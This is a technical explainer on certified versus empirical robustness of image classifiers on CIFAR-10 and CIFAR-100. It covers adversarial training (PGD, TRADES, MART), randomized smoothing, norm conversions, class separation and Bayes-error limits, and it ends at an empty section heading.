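# Certified accuracy of adversarial training and randomized smoothing on CIFAR-100 and other small-margin benchmarks

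## What certified accuracy measures

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no change to the image up to a given size alters the label. It measures how well the classifier withstands adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, often invisible to a person, that make a classifier change its answer. Researchers can also test this by attacking the classifier and counting the test images it still labels correctly.

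A network's accuracy under attack can be far higher than its certified accuracy. In *CTBENCH* (2024), Mao, Balauca and Vechev trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using images that an attack had already altered. The network labelled 88.67% of unmodified test images correctly, and 72.41% after an attack that could shift every pixel value by two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Its certified accuracy against the same shifts was roughly zero. Randomized smoothing, in which a network votes on many noisy copies of each image, gives a classifier that is less accurate on unmodified images. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) lists one that labelled only 78.8% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a certified accuracy of 62.6% against those two-step shifts.

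This gap comes partly from how the researchers trained the two classifiers and partly from what each kind of proof can establish.

### The size of a perturbation

An image $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$, and a norm measures the size of $\delta$. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}$, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i|\delta_i|$. The images $x+\delta$ with $\delta$ of norm at most $r$ form a ball of radius $r$ around $x$, which is round for $\ell_2$ and a box for $\ell_\infty$. Researchers usually write radii as fractions of 255, so an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps of 1/255 at once.

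An $\ell_2$ radius is harder to picture, because the attacker can concentrate the change in one pixel or spread it over many. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain that a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25 or a thousand pixels by 8.

### Three accuracies and their order

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share that it labels correctly with a proof that no perturbation of norm up to $r$ changes the label. The quantity of interest is true robust accuracy, the share that it labels correctly under every such perturbation, whether or not anyone can prove it.

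Computing that fourth number is the hard part. Suppose the network gives a score $f_i(x)$ to each class $i$, and let $y$ be the true class. The network is robust on $x$ exactly when

$$m(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le r}\;\min_{i\ne y}\;\big[f_y(x+\delta)-f_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

is greater than zero. Finding this minimum exactly is NP-hard, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, recall, which in practice means that the worst-case running time explodes as networks grow.

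An attack searches for a bad $\delta$ and evaluates the bracket there. The result is at least $m(x)$, the minimum, so a negative value shows that the network fails on this image. A positive value is inconclusive, because $m(x)$ could still be negative. A verifier, which is a program that tries to prove stability, computes a number that is provably at or below $m(x)$, typically by enclosing all the network's possible outputs in a simpler, larger shape. If that number is positive, the network is proved stable on this image. If it is negative, either the network is vulnerable or the enclosing shape was too big.

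It follows that every certified image is truly robust and every truly robust image survives every attack. For the same classifier, norm, radius and test images, then:

$$\text{certified}\;\le\;\text{true robust}\;\le\;\text{empirical robust}\;\le\;\text{clean}.$$

The last step holds because an image that the classifier mislabels before any attack already counts as a failure. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) states the same ordering in terms of error, with attacks able to overestimate robustness and certificates able to underestimate it. The overestimate can also change as new attacks appear. According to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), empirical robustness is specific to one attack, and a network that resists that attack may still fail against a stronger or unseen one. A valid certificate holds against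 future attacks as well as known ones.

A network's true robust accuracy on a test set lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, so a smaller gap means the true figure is known more precisely. Mao and colleagues trained the same architecture with MTL-IBP, a method that mixes attacked images with provable bounds. At $\ell_\infty$ radius 2/255, it reached 67.69% under attack and 64.41% certified, a gap of about three points. For the adversarially trained network, the range is roughly 0 to 72.41%. That network may well be the more robust of the two, since its range extends above 67.69%.

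The "roughly zero" figure means that the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. If we treat those ten as a random sample, a verifier that could certify 26% of all images would still fail on all ten about one time in twenty. The result is decent evidence that certified accuracy is low under that time limit, but doesn't show that the accuracy is zero.

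### Robust and certifiable are different properties

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. For example, a two-class linear classifier predicts according to the sign of $w^\top x+b$. The distance from $x$ to the nearest point with the other label is exactly $|w^\top x+b|/\|w\|_2$, so certifying a prediction takes one line of arithmetic. If $w$ has length 1 and the score at some image is 0.001, the certified radius is also 0.001, about a quarter of one step in a single colour value. The classifier is certifiable but not robust at that image, because a tiny change can flip the label.

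Conversely, a network trained against strong attacks may be robust but not certifiable with current tools. Its predictions may be stable over the entire ball around most images, while every available verifier runs out of time or returns a bound too loose to prove this.

Whether a prediction can be certified depends on the verifier as well as the network. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey and benchmark of the field, distinguishes complete verifiers, which settle every case given enough time, from incomplete ones, which may fail to certify an image even when the prediction is stable. It reports that complete verifiers can prove high robustness for small networks with strong empirical defences, while most incomplete verifiers can't. It also finds that a network trained for one kind of proof often does badly under another. For example, training a network to predict well on noisy images does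 little to tighten the bounds that a layer-by-layer verifier computes. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean either that the network isn't robust or that the verifier couldn't prove that it is.

A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues note that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate ensures that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image when its prediction is both certified and correct.

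Certified accuracy should be read next to clean accuracy. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything is certifiable at every radius, because no perturbation changes its answer. On CIFAR-10, where cats make up a tenth of the test images, its certified accuracy is 10% at any radius. On a balanced test set with 100 classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a certified accuracy of 1%. A common way to compare models with different clean accuracy is to divide each model's certified accuracy by its clean accuracy, which gives the share of clean accuracy kept. The smoothed classifier with 78.8% clean and 62.6% certified accuracy keeps 79%, and MTL-IBP, with 78.82% clean accuracy, keeps 82%. But the classifier that always answers "cat" keeps 100%, so the ratio alone can make a bad model look good.

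### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

A sound deterministic verifier never certifies an image that has an adversarial example inside the ball. A probabilistic verifier may do so with probability at most $\alpha$, which the user fixes in advance. Li and colleagues' definition requires the randomness to be independent of the input, so this bound holds for every image.

Randomized smoothing gives probabilistic certificates because nobody can compute exactly how often a neural network returns each class under random noise, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the network and set the failure probability $\alpha$ to 0.001, which permits at most ten false certificates on average over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They call their result "approximate" certified accuracy and found that correcting it for such errors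 made a negligible difference. The failure probability is therefore unlikely to explain why smoothing does so much better than adversarial training in the opening comparison. It does matter that the certificate guarantees only the smoothed classifier, which takes the vote, and not the underlying network on its own.

The number of test images often adds more uncertainty than $\alpha$. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at $\ell_2$ radius 0.5, using 500 images. With a sample of that size, the error is about four points in either direction.

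These certificates are proved for real numbers, but computers round, so software can certify a radius that contains adversarial examples. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a two-class classifier that the usual smoothing procedure certifies on all of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at $\ell_2$ radius 3, although each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. Deterministic certifiers can fail in a similar way. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed one that passed 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius within which adversarial examples existed. Both cases were constructed deliberately, so they give little reason to distrust ordinary published figures.

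### Converting between the two norms

Gaussian smoothing naturally yields $\ell_2$ certificates, while most deterministic certified training targets $\ell_\infty$, so comparing them requires converting between norms. If each of $d$ input values changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the squared $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation is at most $d\varepsilon^2$, so the $\ell_\infty$ box of radius $\varepsilon$ fits inside the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. A certificate for that ball therefore also covers the box.

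A CIFAR image has $32\times32\times3=3072$ values, and $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$. An $\ell_2$ ball therefore needs a radius of $55.4\times2/255\approx0.43$ to prove $\ell_\infty$ robustness at 2/255, and about 1.74 to prove it at 8/255.

The conversion is loose because the ball is far larger than the box, which touches it only at the corners. A classifier may be safe everywhere in the box and still fail elsewhere in the ball, so the converted figure is only a lower bound on certified accuracy, as *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) notes. The smoothing results collected in that paper are 62.6% certified accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 and 25.2% at 8/255. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* reports 40.06% at 8/255 for a network designed directly for $\ell_\infty$, with similar clean accuracy (54.30%, against 52.3% for the smoothed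 classifier). The conversion probably accounts for much of the difference in certified accuracy.

Papers on $\ell_2$ robustness commonly report the radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. They are easy to misread next to the 8/255 of $\ell_\infty$ papers, because an attacker who spreads an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255 evenly over all 3,072 values in an image changes each by only 0.65/255. A certificate at 108/255, the largest of the three, guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only 1.95/255, just under the 2/255 that is the smallest in common use on CIFAR-10. Conversely, an $\ell_\infty$ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an $\ell_2$ radius of no more than 8/255, or 0.03, because an $\ell_2$ attacker can put the whole budget into a single value.

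The factor $\sqrt{d}$ also grows with image size. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 48 and 64, and raised the standard deviation of the noise in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. Their results supported the theory that the $\ell_\infty$ radius that smoothing can certify is proportional to the noise level divided by $\sqrt{d}$.

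### The datasets

Four image collections carry most of the published comparisons. The last column applies the conversion above to the smallest radius in common use.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Training images per class | $\ell_2$ radius that covers $\ell_\infty$ 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32×32 | 5,000 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32×32 | 500 | 0.22 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 64×64 | 500 | 0.43 |
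| ImageNet | 1,000 | usually 224×224 | about 1,280 on average | 1.52 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are convenient to compare because they have the same image size and the same number of images (50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing). However, CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many examples of each, so a comparison mixes both effects. Its classes are also closer in meaning. CIFAR-10 excludes pickup trucks so that "automobile" and "truck" don't overlap, while CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five, and a classifier must distinguish maple from oak, or a boy from a man, in images of 32×32 pixels.

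### The families of training methods

Adversarial training, including PGD, TRADES and MART, trains on perturbed images found by an attack. Melis and colleagues describe the loss it minimises as a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training also uses a computed upper bound on that loss, so that a verifier can later prove the network robust. Lipschitz networks limit how much a change in the input can change the output, so the gap between the top two scores gives a certified radius. Randomized smoothing usually trains a base classifier on noisy images and certifies its majority vote, with a radius that grows as the majority gets larger.

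## What makes the margins on CIFAR-100 small

All of these methods need some room, or margin, around an image in which the label can stay the same. Researchers use the word "margin" for three different quantities. Class separation is the distance between the nearest images of different classes, and it depends only on the data. Boundary distance is the distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, and it is the largest radius a valid certificate could give for that image. Logit margin is the true class's output score minus the highest score of any other class, so it measures a difference in scores rather than a distance.

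### Large in one sense, small in another

Suppose an image is a single brightness value $x$ between 0 and 1, and the two classes are "dark" and "light". A classifier computes $k(x-t)$, the score for "light" minus the score for "dark". Its label changes at the threshold $t$, and $k$ sets how steeply the score difference changes with $x$. The dark image has brightness 0.2 throughout.

| Light image at | Threshold $t$ | Steepness $k$ | Class separation | Boundary distance of the dark image | Logit margin of the dark image |
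|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| 0.80 | 0.21 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the threshold at 0.21, the classifier looks very confident about the dark image, although a change of 0.01 flips its label. With the light image at 0.22, the classes nearly touch, and the dark image is far from the decision boundary only because the classifier mislabels the light image.

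Real networks show the same mismatch. Brau and colleagues plot the logit margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a logit margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can't change faster than its input, is more robust on this image despite having a much smaller logit margin. Its certified radius is about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34 by the formula they give for such networks.

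### The limit that the data impose

Class separation limits every method in the same way. Let $x$ and $x'$ be images of different classes at distance $D$, and suppose that a classifier labels both correctly, with certified radii $r$ and $r'$. Take the point

$$z = x+\frac{r}{r+r'}\,(x'-x)$$

on the straight line between them. Its distance from $x$ is $\frac{r}{r+r'}D$ and its distance from $x'$ is $\frac{r'}{r+r'}D$. If $r+r'$ is more than $D$, both distances are smaller than the certified radii, so the classifier would have to give $z$ two labels at once. The two radii can therefore never sum to more than $D$.

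This argument holds for any network, training method or kind of proof. It also holds in any norm, as long as $D$ and the radii use the same one. Restricting the attacker to valid images doesn't change the result, because every point on the line segment between two valid images is also a valid image.

At a common radius $r$, only one image of any pair with different labels that are closer than $2r$ can count towards certified accuracy. If a test set contains $k$ such pairs that share no images, at least $k$ of its images can't count. A close pair of one test image and one training image doesn't by itself limit certified accuracy, which is measured only on test images. It does make learning harder, because fitting the training image robustly pushes the decision boundary towards the test image.

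For the common $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the limit matters only for pairs of images closer than 16/255.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four datasets, including CIFAR-10 but not CIFAR-100, for the closest images with different labels. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, later made the same kind of measurement on CIFAR-100. The table gives both teams' $\ell_\infty$ distances in units of 1/255. It also includes two datasets of digits, MNIST (handwritten) and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

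| Dataset | Classes | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 188 | 207 | 25.5 |
| SVHN | 10 | 24 | 28 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 54 | 56 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 17 | 29 | 8 |

The SVHN training-set figure excludes three images: two copies of one picture with different labels, and one very noisy image. The two teams agree on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet's classes, Yang and colleagues give a minimum of 0.180 and Park and colleagues give 0.235. Only one team reports figures for CIFAR-100.

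Class separation is about three times smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a classifier could certify both members of the closest pair of training images from different classes at a radius of 27/255. On CIFAR-100, it could certify both at the usual radius of 8/255, with 1/255 to spare. The measured distances therefore allow perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-100 training images at 8/255.

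The closest pair of images from different classes is also weak evidence about the rest of the dataset, and one pair can't explain low accuracy over 10,000 test images. Park and colleagues took the smallest distance between images from each pair of classes and averaged it over all pairs of classes. The average is larger on CIFAR-100 (0.371) than on CIFAR-10 (0.309). Some of this difference is an artefact of sample size, because two CIFAR-10 classes have 25 million pairs of training images that might be close, and two CIFAR-100 classes have only 250,000. The overall minimum doesn't have this problem, since each training set contains somewhat more than a billion pairs of images from different classes.

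Some datasets contain identical images with different labels, so the distance between them is zero. *OCCAM* (2024) reports four such duplicates among 40,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet. No classifier can label both copies of an image correctly, at any radius. These duplicates hardly affect certified accuracy, because they make up only 0.01% of the images.

The main limitation of this evidence is that its distances are in $\ell_\infty$, while most Lipschitz networks and smoothed classifiers certify $\ell_2$ radii. An $\ell_\infty$ distance of 17/255 guarantees only that the $\ell_2$ distance is at least 0.067. The true $\ell_2$ distances are probably many times larger, since two different photographs usually differ in nearly every pixel, but the $\ell_\infty$ figures don't establish this.

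### Near-duplicates and wrong labels

CIFAR-100 contains many near-copies, which could produce close pairs across classes. Barz and Denzler (2019) looked for near-copies in both CIFAR datasets in *Do We Train on Test Data?*. They used a small trained network's internal features to find the nearest training image for each test image, and one person inspected the pairs in order of distance until 20 in a row were clearly different. On CIFAR-100, 891 test images had a duplicate in the training set and 104 had one within the test set, together 10% of the test images. On CIFAR-10 the share was 3.25%. These counts depend on how strictly the inspector defines a duplicate, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) puts the CIFAR-10 share at 8% under a broader definition.

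Near-copies of training images in the CIFAR-100 test set narrow the space between classes only if they carry different labels from the originals, and few seem to. Barz and Denzler report that a standard ResNet-110 misclassified 2.9% of the 891 test images that have a duplicate in the training set, against 26.1% of the whole test set. Those errors amount to about 26 images, or roughly a quarter of a percent of the test set. A network that has memorised a training image will usually give a near-copy the same label, so conflicting labels would usually be counted as errors.

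The duplicates make CIFAR-100 look easier than it is. When Barz and Denzler replaced them with new images, the average error rate of six architectures rose by 2.73 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.41 on CIFAR-10. Published certified accuracies on CIFAR-100 are probably inflated too, since a test image is likely to be further from the learned boundary when the training set contains a near-copy of the same class.

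Wrong labels are a separate problem. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) combined an algorithmic search with human checks and estimated that, on average across ten datasets, at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong. If a photograph of a wolf is labeled "fox", a classifier that reliably predicts "wolf" is marked wrong with or without an attack. Label errors therefore lower clean and certified accuracy by similar amounts and do little to explain the large gap between them.

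### Bayes error as a limit on certified accuracy

An image can also be ambiguous without anyone having made a mistake. A blurred animal seen from behind may be a cat or a dog, and if both occur among such images, every classifier will sometimes be wrong. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve,

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1-\max_k\,p(k\mid x)\,\big],$$

where $p(k\mid x)$ is the probability that an image that looks like $x$ belongs to class $k$.

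Zhang and Sun apply this idea to robustness in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. A robust classifier has to give every point in the ball around an image the same label as the image. In effect, this spreads each label over its ball, and the labels mix near the border between two classes. Zhang and Sun prove that this spreading cannot lower the Bayes error. They then derive an upper limit on certified accuracy by subtracting from 100% all the probability close to the best boundary for the spread-out data, plus the remaining ambiguity elsewhere.

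They tested the limit on two artificial two-dimensional datasets, on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100. One of the artificial datasets, Moons, has a known formula for its distribution. On Moons, the limit at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.15 is 85.72% and certified training reached 84.24%, so the limit is close to what is achievable. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they calculate a limit of 67.49%, compared with a best published result of 62.84% in 2023. Mao and colleagues later reported 64.41% for MTL-IBP, which is also below the limit.

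If the 67.49% is right, certified training on CIFAR-10 has little left to gain at this radius. But this figure is much less certain than the one for Moons, because nobody knows the distribution of CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and Sun estimated it by kernel density estimation, which puts a smooth bump on every sample and sums them. With 5,000 images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the chosen width of the bumps. Training images of different classes are at least 54/255 apart, so balls of radius 2/255 around them are far from touching, and the calculated overlap comes from images that the estimate predicts rather than images in the dataset.

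Zhang and Sun anticipate this objection and reply that photography and compression destroy information, so some ambiguity is unavoidable. They cite a relabelling of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators disagreed on the labels of over a third of the images. This shows that the Bayes error is above zero, but it is weaker evidence of how large the error is, because an image counts as ambiguous even if only a few annotators disagree. Zhang and Sun estimate that the Bayes error of their two image datasets is between 3.1% and 5.2%, so most of the loss they calculate comes from spreading the labels, the step that depends on the estimated density.

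The theory also doesn't imply that having more classes makes the limit much worse. One result is that, under a strict definition of robustness, the unavoidable robust error is at least $\frac{K}{K-1}\beta$ for $K$ classes. That factor is 1.11 for ten classes and 1.01 for a hundred. CIFAR-100's limit could still be lower than CIFAR-10's if its images are more ambiguous, which is plausible because its labels include both "boy" and "man", but someone would have to measure that.

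*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) finds that Bayes error still limits accuracy when a classifier needs to withstand only most perturbations in the ball, though the limit is what it would be for a much smaller ball. The certificates of randomized smoothing are also probabilistic, but they cover every perturbation in the ball.

### Overlapping classes or a badly placed boundary

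Boundary distances on CIFAR-100 could be small for two reasons. The classes may overlap, or nearly do, so that no training method could leave enough room between them. This explanation requires that a substantial share of images, not just a few odd pairs, lie within $2r$ of another class or have an ambiguous label. Alternatively, the classes may be far enough apart for a well-placed boundary to exist, but a network trained on 500 images per class to tell each class from 99 others fails to find it and puts its boundary too close to many images.

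Theoretical support for overlap comes from constructed examples. In a well-known example by Tsipras and colleagues, every classifier with high clean accuracy has low accuracy under attack. Yang and colleagues respond that the classes in this example overlap by design, because most of the features are drawn from two normal distributions, whose tails are infinite. The result also holds only for perturbations at least as large as the distance between the two centres, whereas the attack radii used in practice are well below the measured class separation.

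They also prove that separation is enough for robustness. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and label each point with the class of the nearest possible image. Moving an image of class $y$ by less than $r$ keeps it within $r$ of class $y$ and more than $r$ from every other class, so its label stays the same. The proof works for any number of classes, so CIFAR-100's 100 classes don't prevent robustness in principle. However, constructing this classifier requires every image that could ever belong to each class, including those that nobody has photographed, so the proof doesn't provide a way to train one.

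A classifier might be robust but impossible to certify in practice. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that this conflict isn't fundamental either. They cite a result by Leino that, for separated data, there is always a function for which every point's distance to the decision boundary equals the logit margin divided by the function's Lipschitz constant. Anyone who knows that constant can compute the exact certified radius from the logits, so a single function can be accurate, robust and certifiable with little compute.

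Mangal and colleagues concede that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable if the classes aren't separated. They also concede that even if the classes are separated, approximating the ideal function with an ordinary piecewise linear network takes more capacity than learning a boundary that is merely robust, and may not be practical. They base the claim that real data are separated on Yang and colleagues' measurements, which don't include CIFAR-100. For that dataset, the claim depends on Park and colleagues' figures, which show that the classes are barely separated at 8/255.

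Separation between classes in the published images also doesn't prove that the classes are separated in general. Boys and men span a continuous range of ages, so with enough photographs, two nearly identical ones would eventually get different labels. Yang and colleagues accept that classes may come close in the limit of infinite data, but argue that such images are too rare to appear in the test sets. Rarity seems the right standard, since certified accuracy depends on how many images have a close neighbour in another class, not on whether any such pair exists.

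The best evidence for a badly placed boundary is the gap between accuracy under attack on training images and on test images. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially at 0.031 (about 8/255) and attacked it with ten steps of PGD, a standard gradient-based search. Under attack, the network classified 93% of the training images correctly but only 44% of the test images. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the figures were 91% and 49%. Judging by this attack, both networks had found boundaries with room around nearly all the training images but fewer than half of the test images. This doesn't completely rule out overlap, because a flexible network can also memorise separated samples from overlapping classes, but it fits poorly with the idea that close pairs in the data are the obstacle.

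Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, cut the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 43 to 26 points with TRADES. Test accuracy under attack rose by only 3.7 points, so most of the narrowing came from worse performance on the training images. With plain adversarial training, dropout slightly lowered test accuracy under attack.

Park and colleagues object that separation is too weak a condition. In every dataset they measured, some images of the same class are at the maximum $\ell_\infty$ distance from each other, because a pixel value is 0 in one and 1 in the other. A new image may therefore lie closer to another class than to its own. They tested a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image in $\ell_\infty$ distance, and it misclassified 82% of CIFAR-10 test images and 95% of CIFAR-100 test images. (They label these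 numbers as accuracies in their table but discuss them as error rates, which is the only plausible reading.) They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent in the images.

That conclusion goes too far. Tightly clustered classes would guarantee that copying the nearest label works, but Yang and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist without them. The failure of copying the nearest label shows that distance between pixel values is a very poor guide to what an image depicts, so a network can't learn where to put the boundary just by leaving space around its training images. This supports the second explanation more than the first.

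The large number of classes plausibly makes the problem worse. An image's boundary distance is the distance to the nearest region of any other class, so a single nearby region is enough to make it small. If each other class independently had a 1% chance of coming within the radius, then with 9 other classes about 9% of images would have at least one that close, and with 99 about 63% would. The true effect is probably a good deal smaller, because the other classes aren't independent or equally likely to be close. A maple, for example, is much more likely to be confused with one of the four other kinds of tree than with a telephone.

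The classes in CIFAR-10 are also far enough apart to allow much larger perturbations than those that work best in training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) trained networks on randomly perturbed images and found the best overall accuracy when the perturbations were less than a fifth of the size that the class separation would suggest. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, the best size was about twice what the separation would suggest.

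More training images should help if the margins are small because the boundary is badly placed, but not much if they are small because the classes overlap. Brau and colleagues report a finding by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raises certified accuracy by about 5%. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, which is about 3.3 halvings. If the same rule applied to images per class, that alone would lower certified accuracy by around 17 points. This is a rough extrapolation from a different dataset, but it suggests that the shortage of examples could account for a large part of the difference between the two datasets, even if the classes don't overlap.

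## Adversarial training with PGD, TRADES and MART, and how much of it can be proved

Adversarial training is meant to correct a badly placed decision boundary by training the network on images that an attack has pushed towards it. Networks trained this way are far more accurate under attack than ordinary ones, but verifiers can usually prove very little of that robustness, mostly because of what the training loss measures.

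### The PGD objective

Ideally, training would find the weights $\theta$ that minimise the worst loss inside the ball around each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\log\big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{f_i-f_y}\big)$, which is close to zero when the true class's score is far above every other score. If another class scores at least as high as the true class, the loss is at least $\log 2$ (about 0.69). So if the inner maximum is below $\log 2$ for an image, the network is robust on that image.

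Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a perturbation that comes close. The search starts at a random point in the $\ell_\infty$ box and repeats the step

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),\,y\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attack uses only its sign and moves every value by the same amount $\alpha$, because the $\ell_\infty$ box limits each value separately, so changing one value less doesn't allow another to change more. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then clips any value that has left the box. The random start matters because the loss usually has many local peaks, and a search that always started at the original image would tend to climb the same one.

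In a typical recent set-up, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten steps of 2/255 in a box of radius 8/255. The steps total 20/255, enough to cross the whole box, which is 16/255 wide. The network then updates its weights on the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary training image. Computing the extra gradients slows training. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of robust training methods, reports 30 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 for PGD training of a ResNet-18, compared with 3 seconds for ordinary training.

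### What TRADES and MART change

TRADES and MART both add a penalty for letting the output move under attack. They measure the movement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Write $p(x)$ for the network's class probabilities at $x$ and $p_y(x)$ for the probability of the true class. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, the losses are

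$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=L\big(p(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

$$L_{\text{MART}}=L\big(p(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

TRADES applies the ordinary loss to the clean image and uses the perturbed image only in the penalty. Its attack maximises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. MART keeps PGD's loss on the perturbed image and adds a penalty whose weight, $1-p_y(x)$, is largest for images the network misclassifies.

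For example, in a two-class problem with $\lambda=6$ for both methods, the attack lowers the true class's probability by 0.10 on each of three images.

| Image | True-class probability, clean → attacked | PGD loss | TRADES: clean loss + penalty | MART: attacked loss + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the boundary | 0.90 → 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 + 0.22 | 0.22 + 0.02 |
| Near the boundary | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 + 0.12 | 0.80 + 0.05 |
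| Already mislabelled | 0.20 → 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.61 + 0.27 | 2.30 + 0.21 |

The attack flips the label of the second image but not the first, yet the TRADES penalty is almost twice as large for the first. The penalty depends on how far the output moved, not on whether the predicted label changed or what the true label is. For the misclassified image, it pulls the attacked output towards a clean output that is wrong, so only the clean term corrects the mistake. MART's weighting reverses this priority. Its penalty is close to zero for the safe image and ten times larger for the misclassified one, so it concentrates on images near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

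The weight $\lambda$ lets the user trade clean accuracy for robustness. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a WideResNet-28-4 (28 layers, four times the standard width) on CIFAR-10 with TRADES weights of 3, 6 and 9. As the weight increased, clean accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.21% and then 82.40%, while accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks, rose from 47.51% to 49.53% and then 49.88%. PGD training gave 83.00% clean accuracy and 49.12% under AutoAttack, 0.76 points below the best TRADES setting. Under a 20-step PGD attack alone, PGD training reached 53.41%, slightly above the best TRADES result of 53.12%. A network does best against the kind of attack it trained on, so accuracy under that attack is a poor measure of robustness.

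To find out which part of TRADES matters, Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid that generates perturbations with the TRADES attack but trains on them with PGD's cross-entropy loss. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the hybrid reached 87.55% clean accuracy and 44.77% under AutoAttack. PGD reached 83.83% and 46.34%, and TRADES 83.34% and 48.99%. The TRADES attack therefore seems to raise clean accuracy and slightly lower robustness, so the robustness gain must come from the TRADES penalty.

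The penalties also reduce overfitting. In the same experiments, accuracy under a 20-step attack was lower on test images than on training images by 25 points for PGD, 16 for TRADES and 17 for MART.

### An attack bounds the loss from the wrong side

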